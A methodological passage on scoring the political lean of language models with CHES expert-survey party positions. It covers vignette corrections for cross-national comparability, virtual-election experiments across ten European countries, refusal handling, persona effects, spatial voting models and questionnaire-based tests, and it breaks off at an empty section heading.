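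In practice the errors are not independent, because the same experts usually rate both parties. Lindstädt and colleagues recommend a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the existing data. A researcher would draw a new panel at random from a country's experts, allowing the same expert to appear more than once, then recalculate every party score and the model's score. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the model's score depends on which experts answered, but it does not reveal errors that all the experts share.

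Comparisons between models can be much more precise than the position of any one model. Suppose a second model votes 70 times for the party at 3.5 and 30 times for the party at 7. Its score is 4.55, well inside the first model's confidence interval. But both scores depend on the same two party positions, so most of the error cancels out in the difference between them, which is 0.35 with a standard error of only 0.04. A researcher could be confident that the second model's votes lean further right but still unsure whether either model belongs on the left or in the centre.

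## Whether a score means the same in every country

When two models vote on the same Danish parties, their scores depend on the same panel of experts, so much of the panel's error cancels out when the models are compared. It doesn't cancel out this way when a researcher compares one model's votes in Denmark and Poland, because each country's experts rate only that country's parties. If the model's choices average 5.5 on the economic left-right scale in Denmark and 4.5 in Poland, the model may have voted further right in Denmark, or Danish experts may give higher numbers than Polish experts would give to the same parties.

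We cannot tell from the party scores which of these explanations is right. Agreement among a country's experts does not help either, because if Danish experts all placed every party one point too far right, they would still agree with one another. In 2010 the British Labour Party scored about 4, slightly left of centre. In *The European Common Space*, Bakker, Jolly and colleagues ask whether Swedish experts would have considered it centre-right.

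### Invented parties as a common reference

Survey researchers call this problem differential item functioning, meaning that different raters or respondents use the same scale or question differently. Bakker and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2004. Gary King and his co-authors analysed a survey question about how much say people had in getting their government to address their concerns. Chinese respondents reported much more say than Mexican respondents, although Freedom House rated China "not free" and Mexico "partly free". Respondents in both countries had also rated several invented people described in short passages. After King's team used those ratings to adjust the answers, Mexican respondents scored well above Chinese respondents.

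CHES uses anchoring vignettes in the same way, except that its vignettes describe invented parties. De la Cerda and colleagues analyse vignettes about three parties' economic programmes. Party A wants the government to redistribute wealth, protect jobs and regulate business, and would fund social programmes through steeply progressive taxes. Party B wants small government, light regulation, low taxes and substantial privatisation. Party C accepts the market economy but supports welfare policies, particularly investment in education and health. The intended order from left to right is A, C, B.

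Every expert places these parties on the 0–10 scale, whichever country they study. If Danish experts put Party B at 9.5 and Polish experts put it at 8.5, the difference must come from the experts, because both groups read the same description.

This reasoning assumes that everyone understands the descriptions in the same way, an assumption called vignette equivalence. Researchers usually test it by checking whether experts put the parties in the intended order. This test is useful, but it can miss differences in how experts understand a description. For example, a Danish expert reading about "steeply progressive taxes" may imagine a much higher tax rate than an American expert does. Both would put Party A on the left, but researchers using this method would mistake their different understandings of the party for a difference in how they use the scale.

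### Shift and stretch

John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey published a method for correcting such habits in 1977. They worked with American voters who had placed presidential candidates on an ideological scale, and were concerned that voters on the far left would place candidates too far right and voters on the far right would do the reverse. In the form that de la Cerda and colleagues use, the model is:

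Y_ij = α_i + β_i X_j + ε_ij

Here Y_ij is the position that expert *i* gives party *j*, and X_j is the party's true position, meaning its position once the model has removed the experts' habits. The last term, ε_ij, is random error. The other two terms describe the expert:

- The shift, α_i, moves all of an expert's placements in one direction. A positive value means too far right, a negative value too far left, and zero means no shift.
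- The stretch, β_i, changes the distances between parties. An expert with a value above 1 exaggerates them, and one with a value below 1 understates them.

The model uses a standardised scale on which 0 is close to the average party and most parties fall between −2 and 2. Ignoring random error, an expert with a shift of 0.2 and a stretch of 1.2 would place parties whose true positions are −1, 0 and 1 at −1.0, 0.2 and 1.4. The left-wing party is placed correctly only because the shift and stretch cancel out at that position. The right-wing party is placed 0.4 too far right.

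The vignettes can be used to estimate a party's true position from an expert's placement. Suppose the true positions of the left, centre and right vignettes are −1.25, 0 and 1.25, and the same expert places them at −1.3, 0.2 and 1.7. This expert stretches the scale by a factor of 1.2 and then shifts it right by 0.2. If the expert places a real party at 0.8, its corrected position is (0.8 − 0.2)/1.2 = 0.5. A foreign party that an undistorted expert places at 0.8 is therefore further right, despite having the same raw score.

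Nobody knows the true positions of the vignettes either, so researchers have to estimate them along with everything else. De la Cerda and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the left vignette to lie between −1.3 and −1.2 and the right one between 1.2 and 1.3. They use a Bayesian version of the model, which starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it using the data. Unlike the 1977 method, this version can handle missing placements, which occur because Danish experts do not rate Polish parties. It also estimates the uncertainty of each party's position.

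De la Cerda and colleagues also had to choose how freely each expert's shift and stretch could vary. Some versions of the model pull the estimates for unusual experts towards the average, which generally gives better party scores but can hide differences between countries. The researchers chose a version that does not do this, so that those differences had the best chance of showing up. This makes their finding that the differences are small more convincing.

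### Results from 48 countries

The study covers 434 parties in 48 countries. It combines the 2019 European wave with surveys conducted between 2020 and 2023 in Latin America, the United States, Canada, Australia and Israel. The analysis uses responses from 666 of the 735 experts. Most of the others did not rate any vignettes.

On average, experts in every region put the three vignettes in the same order, but at different points on the scale. North American experts placed the centre party considerably further left than experts elsewhere. Danish experts placed the right-wing party further right than other experts did, which de la Cerda and colleagues attribute to Denmark's generous welfare state. Low taxes and privatisation probably seem more radical in Denmark than in a country that already has both.

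The model turns these patterns into the following regional averages, where values of 0 for shift and 1 for stretch mean no distortion.

| Region | Distortion | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Shift of −0.14 | Experts place parties too far left |
| Latin America | Shift of 0.09 | Experts place parties too far right |
| Israel | Stretch of 1.17 | Experts exaggerate the distances between parties |
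| Australia | Stretch of 0.95 | Experts slightly understate those distances |

True party positions have a standard deviation of 0.81 on the standardised scale, so the North American shift is about 17 per cent of a standard deviation and the Latin American one about 11 per cent. On the 0–10 scale, the North American shift is less than 0.4 points. Because of Israel's stretch, a party there with a raw position of 1.0 has a corrected position of about 0.85.

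Raw and corrected party scores have a correlation of 0.992, but across hundreds of parties this mostly reflects the large gaps between left-wing and right-wing ones. The correlation would remain very high even if the scores for one or two countries were badly off, so the size of the corrections is more informative. De la Cerda and colleagues rescaled both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 and found an average difference of 0.022. The difference was no more than 0.057 for 95 per cent of parties, and the largest was 0.099.

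Multiplying these figures by ten converts them to the 0–10 scale, where the correction is at most about 0.2 points for the average party and 1 point for the most affected one. The average correction is smaller than the standard error of 0.29 in the earlier example of a party rated by ten experts. So for most parties, national differences in how experts use the scale affect the score less than which experts happened to reply.

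The differences were much larger between regions than within them. Within Europe and within Latin America, the shift did not vary significantly more between countries than between experts in the same country. The differences in stretch between European countries were statistically significant but small. The sample averages only 14 experts per country, so the test could have missed small differences between countries. Still, the results give little reason to think that Danish and Polish experts would place the same economic programme a whole point apart.

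### Which parties move

The correction moves American parties to the right and Latin American parties to the left. In the United States, it shifts Democrats more than Republicans, particularly Joe Biden and Democrats in the House and Senate. A researcher who used raw scores to compare a model's preference for the Democrats with its preference for the German Social Democrats would therefore place the American choice too far left.

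The correction moved parties near the centre slightly more than parties at the extremes, and it moved parties more when experts disagreed about where to place them. A party's electoral strength and the number of experts who rated it made no significant difference. Even the significant effects were very small. The expected correction was only 0.008 smaller at either end of the 0–1 scale than at the centre.

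De la Cerda and colleagues also tested whether experts' own politics affected how they used the scale. Right-wing experts tended to place parties further left, as Aldrich and McKelvey had feared voters would. The predicted difference between experts at opposite ends of the political spectrum was 0.15 on the standardised scale, about the same as the North American shift. Experts with more extreme views also saw slightly larger distances between parties. Age and gender had no discernible effect.

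These biases partly cancel out when a panel's experts have mixed political views, but not in a country whose political scientists mostly lean the same way. The vignettes can still correct the result if experts rate invented parties the same way they rate real ones. But an expert who dislikes a real party may exaggerate its extremism without doing the same to the invented Party B, which has no leader, history or voters to dislike.

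Researchers can also link countries through experts who know the parties of more than one. Struthers, Hare and Bakker (2019), in *Bridging the pond*, asked scholars who lived in the United States but specialised in another country to place the parties of both. They concluded that these scholars can validly link American and European party positions. Such experts rate real parties, so the method doesn't depend on how people read a vignette, but few scholars know two party systems well enough.

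### Earlier tests within Europe

CHES first included vignettes in 2010, for the economic scale only and with different wording. *Anchoring the Experts* (2014) used them to test whether a 7 in Sweden means the same as a 7 in the United Kingdom, and found only limited differences between countries. *The European Common Space* used them to calculate corrected positions for 118 parties in 14 countries, from the answers of 224 experts. It left out Greece, where experts gave two of the three invented parties the same average position, although one would cut social spending before raising taxes and the other wanted small government and privatisation.

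Correcting the scores changed the order of parties within countries only slightly. The correlation between the orders before and after correction was at least 0.90 in nearly every country, and the lowest was 0.81. The Workers' Party of Belgium was furthest left and Denmark's Liberal Alliance furthest right in both the raw and the corrected data.

The 2014 wave added vignettes for GAL-TAN and European integration. In *Analyzing the Cross-National Comparability of Party Positions*, Bakker, Jolly and Polk (2022) used them to correct the scores of 249 parties rated by 333 experts. Raw and corrected scores correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 across the three scales. The correction changed the ranking of parties least on GAL-TAN, and 97.6 per cent of experts put the GAL-TAN vignettes in the right order. The researchers had expected GAL-TAN to cause the most trouble, because the issues that make up cultural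 conflict vary from country to country.

Scores on European integration changed the most. Most of the large changes were among parties that support the EU, and scores for Christian Democratic parties changed more than those for any other party family. Bakker and colleagues tentatively suggest that experts may overstate these parties' support for the EU because of their historical role in building it.

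Parties rated by fewer experts changed rank more on GAL-TAN and European integration, while the effect on the economic scale was not significant. Researchers who compare a model's GAL-TAN position across countries should therefore be more careful with countries where few experts replied. These results apply only to Europe, and no comparable test covers GAL-TAN scores for the United States or Latin America, where de la Cerda and colleagues found the largest shifts on the economic scale.

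### The general left-right scale

The general left-right scale is the hardest of the three to test, and de la Cerda and colleagues note that it still needs its own vignettes. The nearest substitute is a survey of voters in Lin and Lee's *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national (in)comparability of survey measures*. They wrote descriptions of a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing party, covering economic regulation, redistribution, the size of government and cultural diversity, and in early 2020 showed them to about 2,000 people in each of nine European countries.

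They measured how much of the variation in placements came from the respondents' countries:

R = (σ²_country + σ²_country×vignette) / (σ²_vignette + σ²_country + σ²_country×vignette)

The term σ²_vignette is the variance due to real differences between the vignettes, which respondents everywhere should notice. The term σ²_country is the variance due to respondents in some countries placing all the vignettes further left or right, and σ²_country×vignette is the variance due to countries differing on particular vignettes. R would be 0 if nationality made no difference. It was 0.112 for voters and 0.903 for the Chinese and Mexican question about having a say in government. Lin and Lee applied the same measure to the CHES experts who rated the 2010 economic vignettes and got 0.011.

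Voters in Poland and Hungary used the scale very differently from voters in the other seven countries. This is a reason to be cautious about general left-right scores from Central and Eastern Europe, although it does not show that experts there also use the scale differently.

Lin and Lee say their vignettes can detect when people in two countries choose different numbers for the same programme. But people may also include different policies in their idea of "left" and "right", or think more about party loyalties and social groups than policies. The vignettes cannot detect these differences because they tell respondents which policies to consider.

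The invented left-wing party is on the left on all four subjects, and the invented right-wing party is on the right on all four. Some real parties are mixed, such as Poland's Law and Justice, which leans left on economics but is culturally conservative. Their general score depends on how much weight an expert gives each dimension. Suppose a party stands at 3 on the economic scale and 9 on GAL-TAN. An expert who weights the two equally gives it a 6, while one who gives culture three-quarters of the weight gives it a 7.5. Both experts would give an 8 to a party that stands at 8 on both scales.

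No single shift or rescaling of the scores can correct this disagreement, because it varies by party. If Lachat is right that culture matters more at the right end of the scale, experts everywhere may change their weights in a similar way, and their scores would remain comparable. Nobody has tested this with vignettes that describe a party with mixed positions. Until someone does, a researcher who finds that a model's general left-right score differs between Poland and the Netherlands should check whether its economic and GAL-TAN scores differ too. If neither differs, experts in the two countries probably weight the dimensions differently.

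## Scoring a model by the parties and candidates it chooses

The most direct way to score a language model with party positions is to hold a virtual election, count the model's votes and look up the scores of the parties it chose. In March 2025 Ricciuti published such votes for ten European countries. He labelled the candidates "left" and "right" himself instead of using CHES, so his data also show what the survey could add.

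### Ten elections, four models

Ricciuti took the idea from *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), in which Yujin Potter and colleagues asked several models to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The models clearly favoured Biden, and Ricciuti wanted to know whether models would also lean left in other countries. He picked one left-wing and one right-wing candidate per country and asked GPT-4o (OpenAI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), Mistral Large (Mistral AI) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) to choose between them. All four date from between August 2024 and February 2025, so the results describe models that are now several generations old.

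Ricciuti had each model vote 100 times in each election and swapped the order of the names in half of the runs. The settings made the model sample each word according to the probabilities it assigned, instead of always picking the most likely word. If a candidate wins 80 of 100 runs, the model has a roughly 80 per cent chance of choosing that candidate when given this prompt.

The table gives the votes for the left candidate, the votes for the right candidate and the refusals, in that order.

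| Country | Left and right candidates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Large | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Scholz, Merz | 86 / 0 / 14 | 96 / 3 / 1 | 94 / 6 / 0 | 98 / 2 / 0 |
| France | Mélenchon, Le Pen | 21 / 0 / 79 | 6 / 0 / 94 | 93 / 7 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Italy | Schlein, Meloni | 71 / 0 / 29 | 21 / 70 / 9 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 72 / 28 / 0 |
| Spain | Sánchez, Abascal | 49 / 0 / 51 | 99 / 0 / 1 | 99 / 1 / 0 | 99 / 1 / 0 |
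| Poland | Czarzasty, Kaczyński | 7 / 0 / 93 | 57 / 2 / 41 | 47 / 53 / 0 | 74 / 26 / 0 |
| Romania | Ciolacu, Cîțu | 62 / 0 / 38 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 62 / 38 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Netherlands | Klaver, Wilders | 61 / 0 / 39 | 95 / 0 / 5 | 68 / 32 / 0 | 51 / 49 / 0 |
| Belgium | Magnette, De Wever | 77 / 4 / 19 | 91 / 9 / 0 | 51 / 49 / 0 | 79 / 21 / 0 |
| Czechia | Hamáček, Okamura | 24 / 7 / 69 | 79 / 2 / 19 | 62 / 38 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
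| Sweden | Andersson, Åkesson | 41 / 0 / 59 | 90 / 0 / 10 | 82 / 18 / 0 | 99 / 1 / 0 |

Ricciuti declared a winner only if the most common answer was significantly ahead of both others. The paper lists 28 of the 40 results as wins for the left and one as a win for the right, when Claude preferred Giorgia Meloni to Elly Schlein. Seven results were ties, and in four the model mostly refused. One of the left's 28 wins must be a mistake, because GPT-4o refused to vote in that election, Poland's, 93 times out of 100. Under Ricciuti's rule that result is a refusal, which leaves 27 wins for the left.

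The ties include two kinds of result. Mistral Large split its Belgian votes 51 to 49, which is a tie between the candidates. GPT-4o's Spanish result also counts as a tie, although Santiago Abascal got no votes, because the refusals roughly equalled the votes for Pedro Sánchez. If we ignore refusals, the left candidate got more votes in 36 of the 40 results.

A hundred runs of one prompt are not independent pieces of evidence, because they all depend on the same wording and the same two names. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) also sent identical queries many times, so they averaged the repeated runs and treated each query as one observation. For small numbers of queries, they used a sign-flip test, which calculates how often a result as lopsided as the observed one would appear if each departure from the expected value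 were equally likely to go in either direction.

The same test works on Ricciuti's ten elections. Mistral Large had the weakest lean of the four models, and its left vote differed from 50 by +44 in Germany, +43 in France, −1 in Italy and so on, for a total of +207. Only 14 of the 1,024 ways to assign plus and minus signs to these ten differences give a total at least that far from zero, so the probability of this happening by chance is about 1.4 per cent. Even the weakest lean is unlikely to be an accident of which countries Ricciuti chose, although it could depend on which candidates he chose.

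### Refusals and default answers

GPT-4o refused to vote in 490 of its 1,000 runs and Claude in 180, while Mistral Large and Gemini never refused. Researchers can count refusals in the total or leave them out, and this choice changes which model looks most left-leaning.

| Model | Left votes as a share of all runs | Left votes as a share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82% | 82% |
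| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 90% |
| Mistral Large | 71% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 98% |

GPT-4o is the least left-leaning model in one column and the most left-leaning in the other. Neither column is clearly right, because nobody knows how the model would have voted in the runs where it refused. The left's share would be 50 per cent if all the missing votes had gone to the right and 99 per cent if they had all gone to the left. By reporting this range, a study avoids making assumptions about the refusals.

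Refusals also vary by country. Claude refused 94 times in the French election, once each in the German and Spanish elections, and never in the Romanian or Belgian ones. An average of the votes cast therefore gives France very little weight. In Poland, GPT-4o cast just seven votes, all for the left, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the left's share runs from 59 to 100 per cent. Damião and colleagues also found that refusal rates differed substantially between countries, and that they differed between the chatbot's website and its programming interface.

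Forcing a model to answer does not solve the problem, because the model may fall back on a default answer. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), nine models read the official booklets for Swiss referendums and voted on the proposals. Two models voted No on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, whether the proposal came from the left or the right. On the left-wing proposals alone, these two models would have looked right-wing.

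In a two-candidate election, the equivalent default is to choose whichever name comes first. Swapping the names prevents this habit from favouring either side but also hides it, because a model that always picks the first name will finish at exactly 50 to 50, the same result as an indifferent model. Gemini's 50 to 50 in Czechia and 51 to 49 in the Netherlands could reflect either the habit or indifference. Ricciuti's tables combine the two orders, and reporting them separately would show which explanation is correct.

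### Voting as someone else

In a second experiment, Ricciuti told the models to impersonate either "a very intelligent and knowledgeable person" or "a very stupid and ignorant person" before they voted. He chose these traits because they are vague and hard to link statistically to voting left or right. By contrast, reports on how men, women and various social groups vote are common, so a model could have learned those patterns.

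The intelligent persona made little difference, except that GPT-4o refused more often. The ignorant persona changed most of the results. The results for Claude, Mistral Large and Gemini combined were as follows.

| Prompt | Left wins | Right wins | Ties or refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 22 | 1 | 7 |
| Intelligent persona | 23 | 1 | 6 |
| Ignorant persona | 5 | 22 | 3 |

GPT-4o mostly refused when asked to vote as an ignorant person, while Claude refused less often than before. In the French election, Claude's refusals fell from 94 to 8, and all 92 of its votes went to Marine Le Pen.

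Ricciuti suggests that the models may associate right-wing voters with lower intelligence and less knowledge, and proposes testing this by asking models to describe typical voters of each side. A model might instead treat its usual choice as the correct answer and pick the other one when told to be ignorant. Claude's Italian result counts against this second explanation. Claude already chose Meloni over Schlein by 70 votes to 21, so a reversal would have moved it towards Schlein, but it gave Meloni 98 votes when told to be ignorant.

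The size of the shift also varied with the candidates. When answering as an ignorant person, Gemini gave all its votes to Le Pen in France. In Romania, where the right-wing candidate, Florin Cîțu, came from the mainstream National Liberals, it still preferred the left-wing candidate by 69 to 31. These two results would fit a stereotype that radical right voters in particular are ignorant, but the result in Spain does not, since Gemini still gave Sánchez 97 votes against Abascal, leader of the radical right party Vox.

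A single sentence in the prompt turned most of the results from left to right. Any score therefore describes a model's answers to a particular prompt, and researchers should repeat the election with several neutral wordings before attributing the score to the model. The language of the prompt could matter too. Ricciuti used English for all ten countries. In the Swiss study, models answered between 50 and 98 per cent of questions the same way in different languages, depending on the model.

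### What party scores add to the labels

CHES shows that Ricciuti's ten contests offer different kinds of choice, which the labels do not distinguish. Rovny and colleagues count the parties of Le Pen, Abascal, Jarosław Kaczyński and Geert Wilders as radical right, whereas Friedrich Merz leads Germany's Christian Democrats, a party of the mainstream right. Abascal's Vox and Le Pen's National Rally are also close to the right-hand end of the general left-right scale. A model that rejects Merz has therefore turned down a more moderate party than one that rejects Abascal, whose party is among the most right-wing in Europe.

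The issues that divide the candidates also differ from pair to pair. Rovny and colleagues describe Vox as decisively further right on economics than National Rally, Wilders's Party for Freedom (PVV) and Kaczyński's Law and Justice (PiS). A vote against Abascal could be a vote against his economic or cultural policy, but a vote against Kaczyński is hard to read as a rejection of free-market economics, because PiS leans left on economics.

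The ten pairs differ in too many ways at once to separate the two dimensions. Mistral Large and Gemini each gave Sánchez 99 votes against Abascal, but they gave Włodzimierz Czarzasty only 47 and 74 against Kaczyński, whose party is not right-wing on economics. That gap might suggest that economics drove the votes, but the same models gave Jean-Luc Mélenchon 93 and 100 against Le Pen, whose party is not right-wing on economics either. A researcher could separate the dimensions by choosing pairs that are far apart on one CHES scale and close together on the other.

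The 2024 survey rates the positions of party leaderships, so a party's score fits a candidate best when the candidate leads the party. Two of Ricciuti's candidates had already stepped down as leaders, Jan Hamáček of the Czech Social Democrats in 2021 and Cîțu in 2022, so the 2024 scores for their parties would describe the positions of other leaders.

The choice of survey wave can matter just as much. *The Geometry of Alliances* (2026), which models how French voters move between candidates from the first round of an election to the second, found that 2019 CHES scores performed very poorly for the 2024 election. The paper attributes this to the scores being older than the parties' responses to the pandemic, inflation and the war in Ukraine. Ricciuti's prompt refers to the next election, so the 2024 wave would be the natural choice for his data.

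Researchers can take simple labels from the survey. Pew Research Center's *Right-Wing Populism in the Decade Since Brexit* applies its usual cut-offs of 4.5 and 5.5 to the 2024 general left-right scores. It checks the result against a second expert survey, the 2023 Populism and Political Parties Expert Survey (POPPA), in which 324 experts rated 312 parties. Each party that Pew classifies as populist falls in the same group under both surveys. This is good evidence that the labels of radical right parties do not depend on one panel of experts, but the comparison covers few of the mainstream parties in Ricciuti's pairs.

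### The weighted mean and its menu

The vote-weighted average described earlier can be written as:

S = Σ wₖxₖ / Σ wₖ

Here *xₖ* is the CHES score of party *k* and *wₖ* is the number of votes the model gave it. The result depends heavily on which parties the model can choose from.

Suppose that in each of two countries a model gives the left-wing party 80 per cent of its votes and the right-wing party 20 per cent. If the parties stand at 4 and 6 in the first country, the model's score there is 4.4. If they stand at 1 and 9 in the second, its score is 2.6. The same split of votes makes the model look moderate in the first country and firmly left-wing in the second.

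When a model votes the same way every time, its score is the position of the party it chose. In 15 of Ricciuti's 40 results, the right-wing candidate received no votes. The weighted mean in those cases would be the left-wing party's CHES score, whether the opponent was a Christian Democrat or a radical right leader. A model that always chose Mélenchon would therefore look more left-wing than one that always chose Olaf Scholz, even if each had just picked the less right-wing of two candidates.

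A ballot that lists every party reduces this problem but creates another. If a country has parties at 2, 3, 4 and 8, a model that chooses at random will score 4.25 on average, because three of the four parties are on the left. Researchers should therefore compare a model's score with the score from random voting, and perhaps also with the average for the country's voters. Neither comparison makes scores from different countries fully comparable, because the distances between the parties still vary.

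### The nearest-party rule

A better approach is to estimate where on the scale a voter would stand if they voted as the model did. Political scientists often assume that voters prefer the party closest to them. If the model's position is *x*, we can write the appeal of a party at *xₚ* as −k(x − xₚ)², so appeal falls as distance grows. The constant *k* measures how much distance matters. If *k* is zero, the model votes at random.

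The difference in appeal between a left-wing party at *x_L* and a right-wing party at *x_R* is:

k(x − x_R)² − k(x − x_L)² = 2k(x_R − x_L)(m − x)

Here *m* is the midpoint between the two parties. The logistic function turns this difference into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2k(x_R − x_L)(m − x)))

A model to the left of the midpoint will usually vote for the left-wing party, and will do so more consistently if the parties are far apart. With *k* set to 0.1, a model at 4 votes left 60 per cent of the time if the parties stand at 4 and 6, and 83 per cent of the time if they stand at 1 and 9. The weighted mean would give the same model a score of 4.8 in the first election and 2.3 in the second.

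We can also use the rule to estimate a model's position from its votes, but one pair of parties is not enough. If a model chooses a party at 4 over a party at 6 in 80 per cent of its votes, the model could be at 4 with a *k* of 0.35 or at 2 with a *k* of 0.12, so we learn only that it is to the left of 5.

Two pairs with different midpoints can settle the matter. Suppose a model gives the left-wing party 31 per cent of the votes when the parties stand at 2 and 6, and 92 per cent when they stand at 4 and 8. The logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), is −0.80 for the first pair and 2.44 for the second. This gives two equations:

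−0.80 = 8k(4 − x)

2.44 = 8k(6 − x)

Subtracting the first from the second gives *k* = 0.20, and then *x* = 4.5. The model's preference switches from right to left as the midpoint moves from 4 to 6, so its position must lie between those two values.

A single election with three or more parties can also place a model on the left-right scale, because each pair of parties has its own midpoint. If parties at 2, 5 and 8 get 38, 51 and 11 per cent of a model's votes, the same calculation puts the model at about 4.

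Ricciuti's data rarely contain such a switch, because almost every pair produced a majority for the left. They mostly show that a model is to the left of various midpoints, some of which are far to the right. If the Spanish Socialists stood at 4 and Vox at its 2019 score of 9.7, the midpoint between them would be 6.85. A centre-right voter at 6 would also choose Sánchez, the Socialist, so the near-unanimous Spanish votes are weak evidence that the models are left-wing.

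The German contest is much more informative. All four models voted overwhelmingly for Scholz. If the two parties stood at 4 and 6, for example, the midpoint would be 5, and these votes would suggest that the models are left of it. A better experiment would include contests between candidates on the same side of the spectrum, such as a Green against a Social Democrat or a Christian Democrat against a radical right candidate. These would show where on the spectrum a model's preference switches.

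When parties have both economic left-right and GAL-TAN scores, the exponent in the formula becomes the sum of two such terms, one for each scale. If both parties have the same economic score, the economic term is zero, so the vote provides no information about the model's economic position.

### Famous names and sitting prime ministers

The nearest-party rule assumes that a model responds only to a party's position. When a model is given a politician's name, it also responds to everything else it has learned about that person. Some politicians appear in much more of the training text than others. According to *Cross-National Evidence of Disproportionate Media Visibility for the Radical Right* (2026), the radical right received outsized coverage before the 2024 European elections. Heavy coverage could make a candidate's name a more likely reply, or a less likely one if much of the coverage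 is critical.

Whether a candidate holds office may also affect a model's choice. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in October 2024, four of Ricciuti's candidates were heads of government: Scholz, Sánchez, Marcel Ciolacu and Meloni. Claude preferred all four, with 96, 99, 100 and 70 votes respectively. Meloni was the only right-wing candidate it preferred. Holding office can't explain every model's votes, since GPT-4o and Gemini both preferred Schlein to Meloni.

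We can add such advantages to the rule as a constant *c*, which is positive if the left-wing candidate benefits:

P(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[2k(x_R − x_L)(m − x) + c]))

Suppose a model stands at 6, to the right of centre, and chooses between parties at 3 and 7, with *k* at 0.1. With no advantage for either candidate, it would vote for the left-wing party 31 per cent of the time. If the left-wing candidate's name adds an advantage of 1.5 on this scale, that share rises to 67 per cent, and the model appears to lean left.

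A researcher cannot separate *c* from the model's position with one election, but can with many if the famous or governing candidate is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The researcher could also run the same contest twice, once with the candidates' names and once with short descriptions of their parties' policies instead.

Reactions to the parties may also be part of *c*. Chen and colleagues compared models' votes on parliamentary motions with those of real parties and report a clear negative bias toward right-conservative parties, in addition to the models' left-leaning or centrist tendencies. If a model is more biased against such a party than their policy differences predict, its votes against that party will make it look further left than its policy views are. Models may also lack the information about parties needed to vote by position.

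### Ratings and recommendations

Researchers can also ask a model to rate every party. A model that always votes for the same party may rate the second-placed party almost as highly, and its votes would not show this. However, if ratings replace votes in the weighted mean, the result depends on how the researcher numbers the rating scale.

Suppose three parties sit at 2, 5 and 8 on the left-right scale, and a model rates them 6, 7 and 4 out of 10. The mean of the party positions, weighted by these ratings, is 4.6. On a rating scale from −5 to 5, the same opinions would give ratings of 1, 2 and −1, and the weighted mean would be 2.

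Fitting a curve to the ratings avoids this problem. Under the nearest-party rule, ratings should peak at the model's own position and fall on both sides. The parabola through the three ratings peaks at 4.25 on either version of the rating scale. Researchers need at least three parties to fit a parabola, and more to check whether the ratings follow it.

Recommendations are harder to interpret because they are meant to suit the user. If a user describes free-market, socially conservative views and the model recommends a right-wing party, the recommendation reflects the user's leaning. The model's own effect is the difference in position between the party it recommends and the party that fits the user best. If users whose best match stands at 7 receive recommendations that average 5.5, the model has shifted its recommendations 1.5 points to the left. Only a test with users from across the spectrum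 would show whether the model shifts everyone's recommendations to the left or towards the centre.

### Counting mentions

A model may also favour some parties by mentioning them more often. Damião and colleagues measured this in the week before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They put neutral questions, such as "Who should I vote for in European elections 2024?", to four search engines and two chatbots, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. They counted the parties, politicians and political groups mentioned in the results, which included 128 chatbot answers.

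They combined the CHES party families into five groups: radical left, mainstream left, Greens, mainstream right and radical right. This grouping doesn't use the survey's scores, so it cannot show how far apart two parties are. It also puts regionalist parties in the radical right group, although a regionalist party can be left-wing. They also credit the 2024 survey to 69 experts instead of 609.

The study measured whether a group appeared too often by subtracting its expected share of mentions from its actual share. The expected share came from opinion polls, the previous election or news coverage. On Google, the radical right's share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 above its previous election result and 17 above its share of news coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more often than polls and past results would predict, but not more often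 than the news did. It mentioned the Greens more often than most of these benchmarks would predict.

The version of GPT-4o that Ricciuti tested gave right-wing candidates only 11 votes out of 1,000, while the version that Damião and colleagues tested mentioned the radical right more often than its electoral strength would predict. These findings are compatible because a model can mention a party often without supporting it. Damião and colleagues did not measure tone, so an answer that criticises a radical right party counts the same as one that recommends it. If a researcher used these mentions to calculate the weighted mean, a model that often warned its users about the radical right would appear to lean towards it.

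## Scoring a model by its agreement with left, centre and right parties

When a researcher asks a model to vote for, rate or discuss parties, the model responds to the parties' names as well as their policies. Researchers can remove the names by asking whether the model agrees with policy statements from voting advice applications, such as a call for higher taxes on top earners. They use CHES only after the model has answered, to sort the parties into left, centre and right.

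Researchers tried such questionnaires soon after ChatGPT came out. Leiden University (2023) reported on a test with the Dutch questionnaire StemWijzer, which found a left-wing bias. In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) trained versions of Meta's Llama Chat on the speeches of individual parties in the European Parliament. On the EUandI questionnaire, these versions moved substantially towards the parties whose speeches they were trained on. This is evidence that a questionnaire can detect political differences between models.

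### 239 statements and three groups

*Beyond prompt brittleness*, by Tanise Ceron and colleagues, combines this kind of test with CHES. The researchers collected 239 statements from questionnaires for elections held between 2021 and 2023: 60 from Switzerland, 38 from Germany, 37 from Hungary, 30 each from Italy and the Netherlands, 24 from Spain and 20 from Poland. They gave the models all the statements in English translation.

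In most countries the parties answered the questionnaire themselves. In Hungary experts answered for them. In Switzerland individual candidates answered, so the researchers took the majority answer within each party. They also reduced the usual five options to agree, disagree and neutral. This lost little information, since the distances between parties before and after the change had an average correlation of 0.96.

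They then grouped the parties by their 2019 CHES scores, with parties below 4 on the left, those from 4 to 6 in the centre and those above 6 on the right. Some Polish coalitions were too recent to have a score, so the researchers averaged the scores of their member parties. An average can misplace a broad coalition. For example, an alliance between parties at 3 and 7 would count as centrist.

The researchers used Wikipedia to label Switzerland's six main parties because, they said, the survey did not cover the country. But the 2019 codebook by Bakker and colleagues lists eight Swiss parties. The researchers cite the trend file by Jolly et al. (2022), which combines several waves for EU member states, and this may be why they found no Swiss scores. As a result, a quarter of the statements come from a country whose parties they grouped without using CHES.

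### Testing whether an answer is stable

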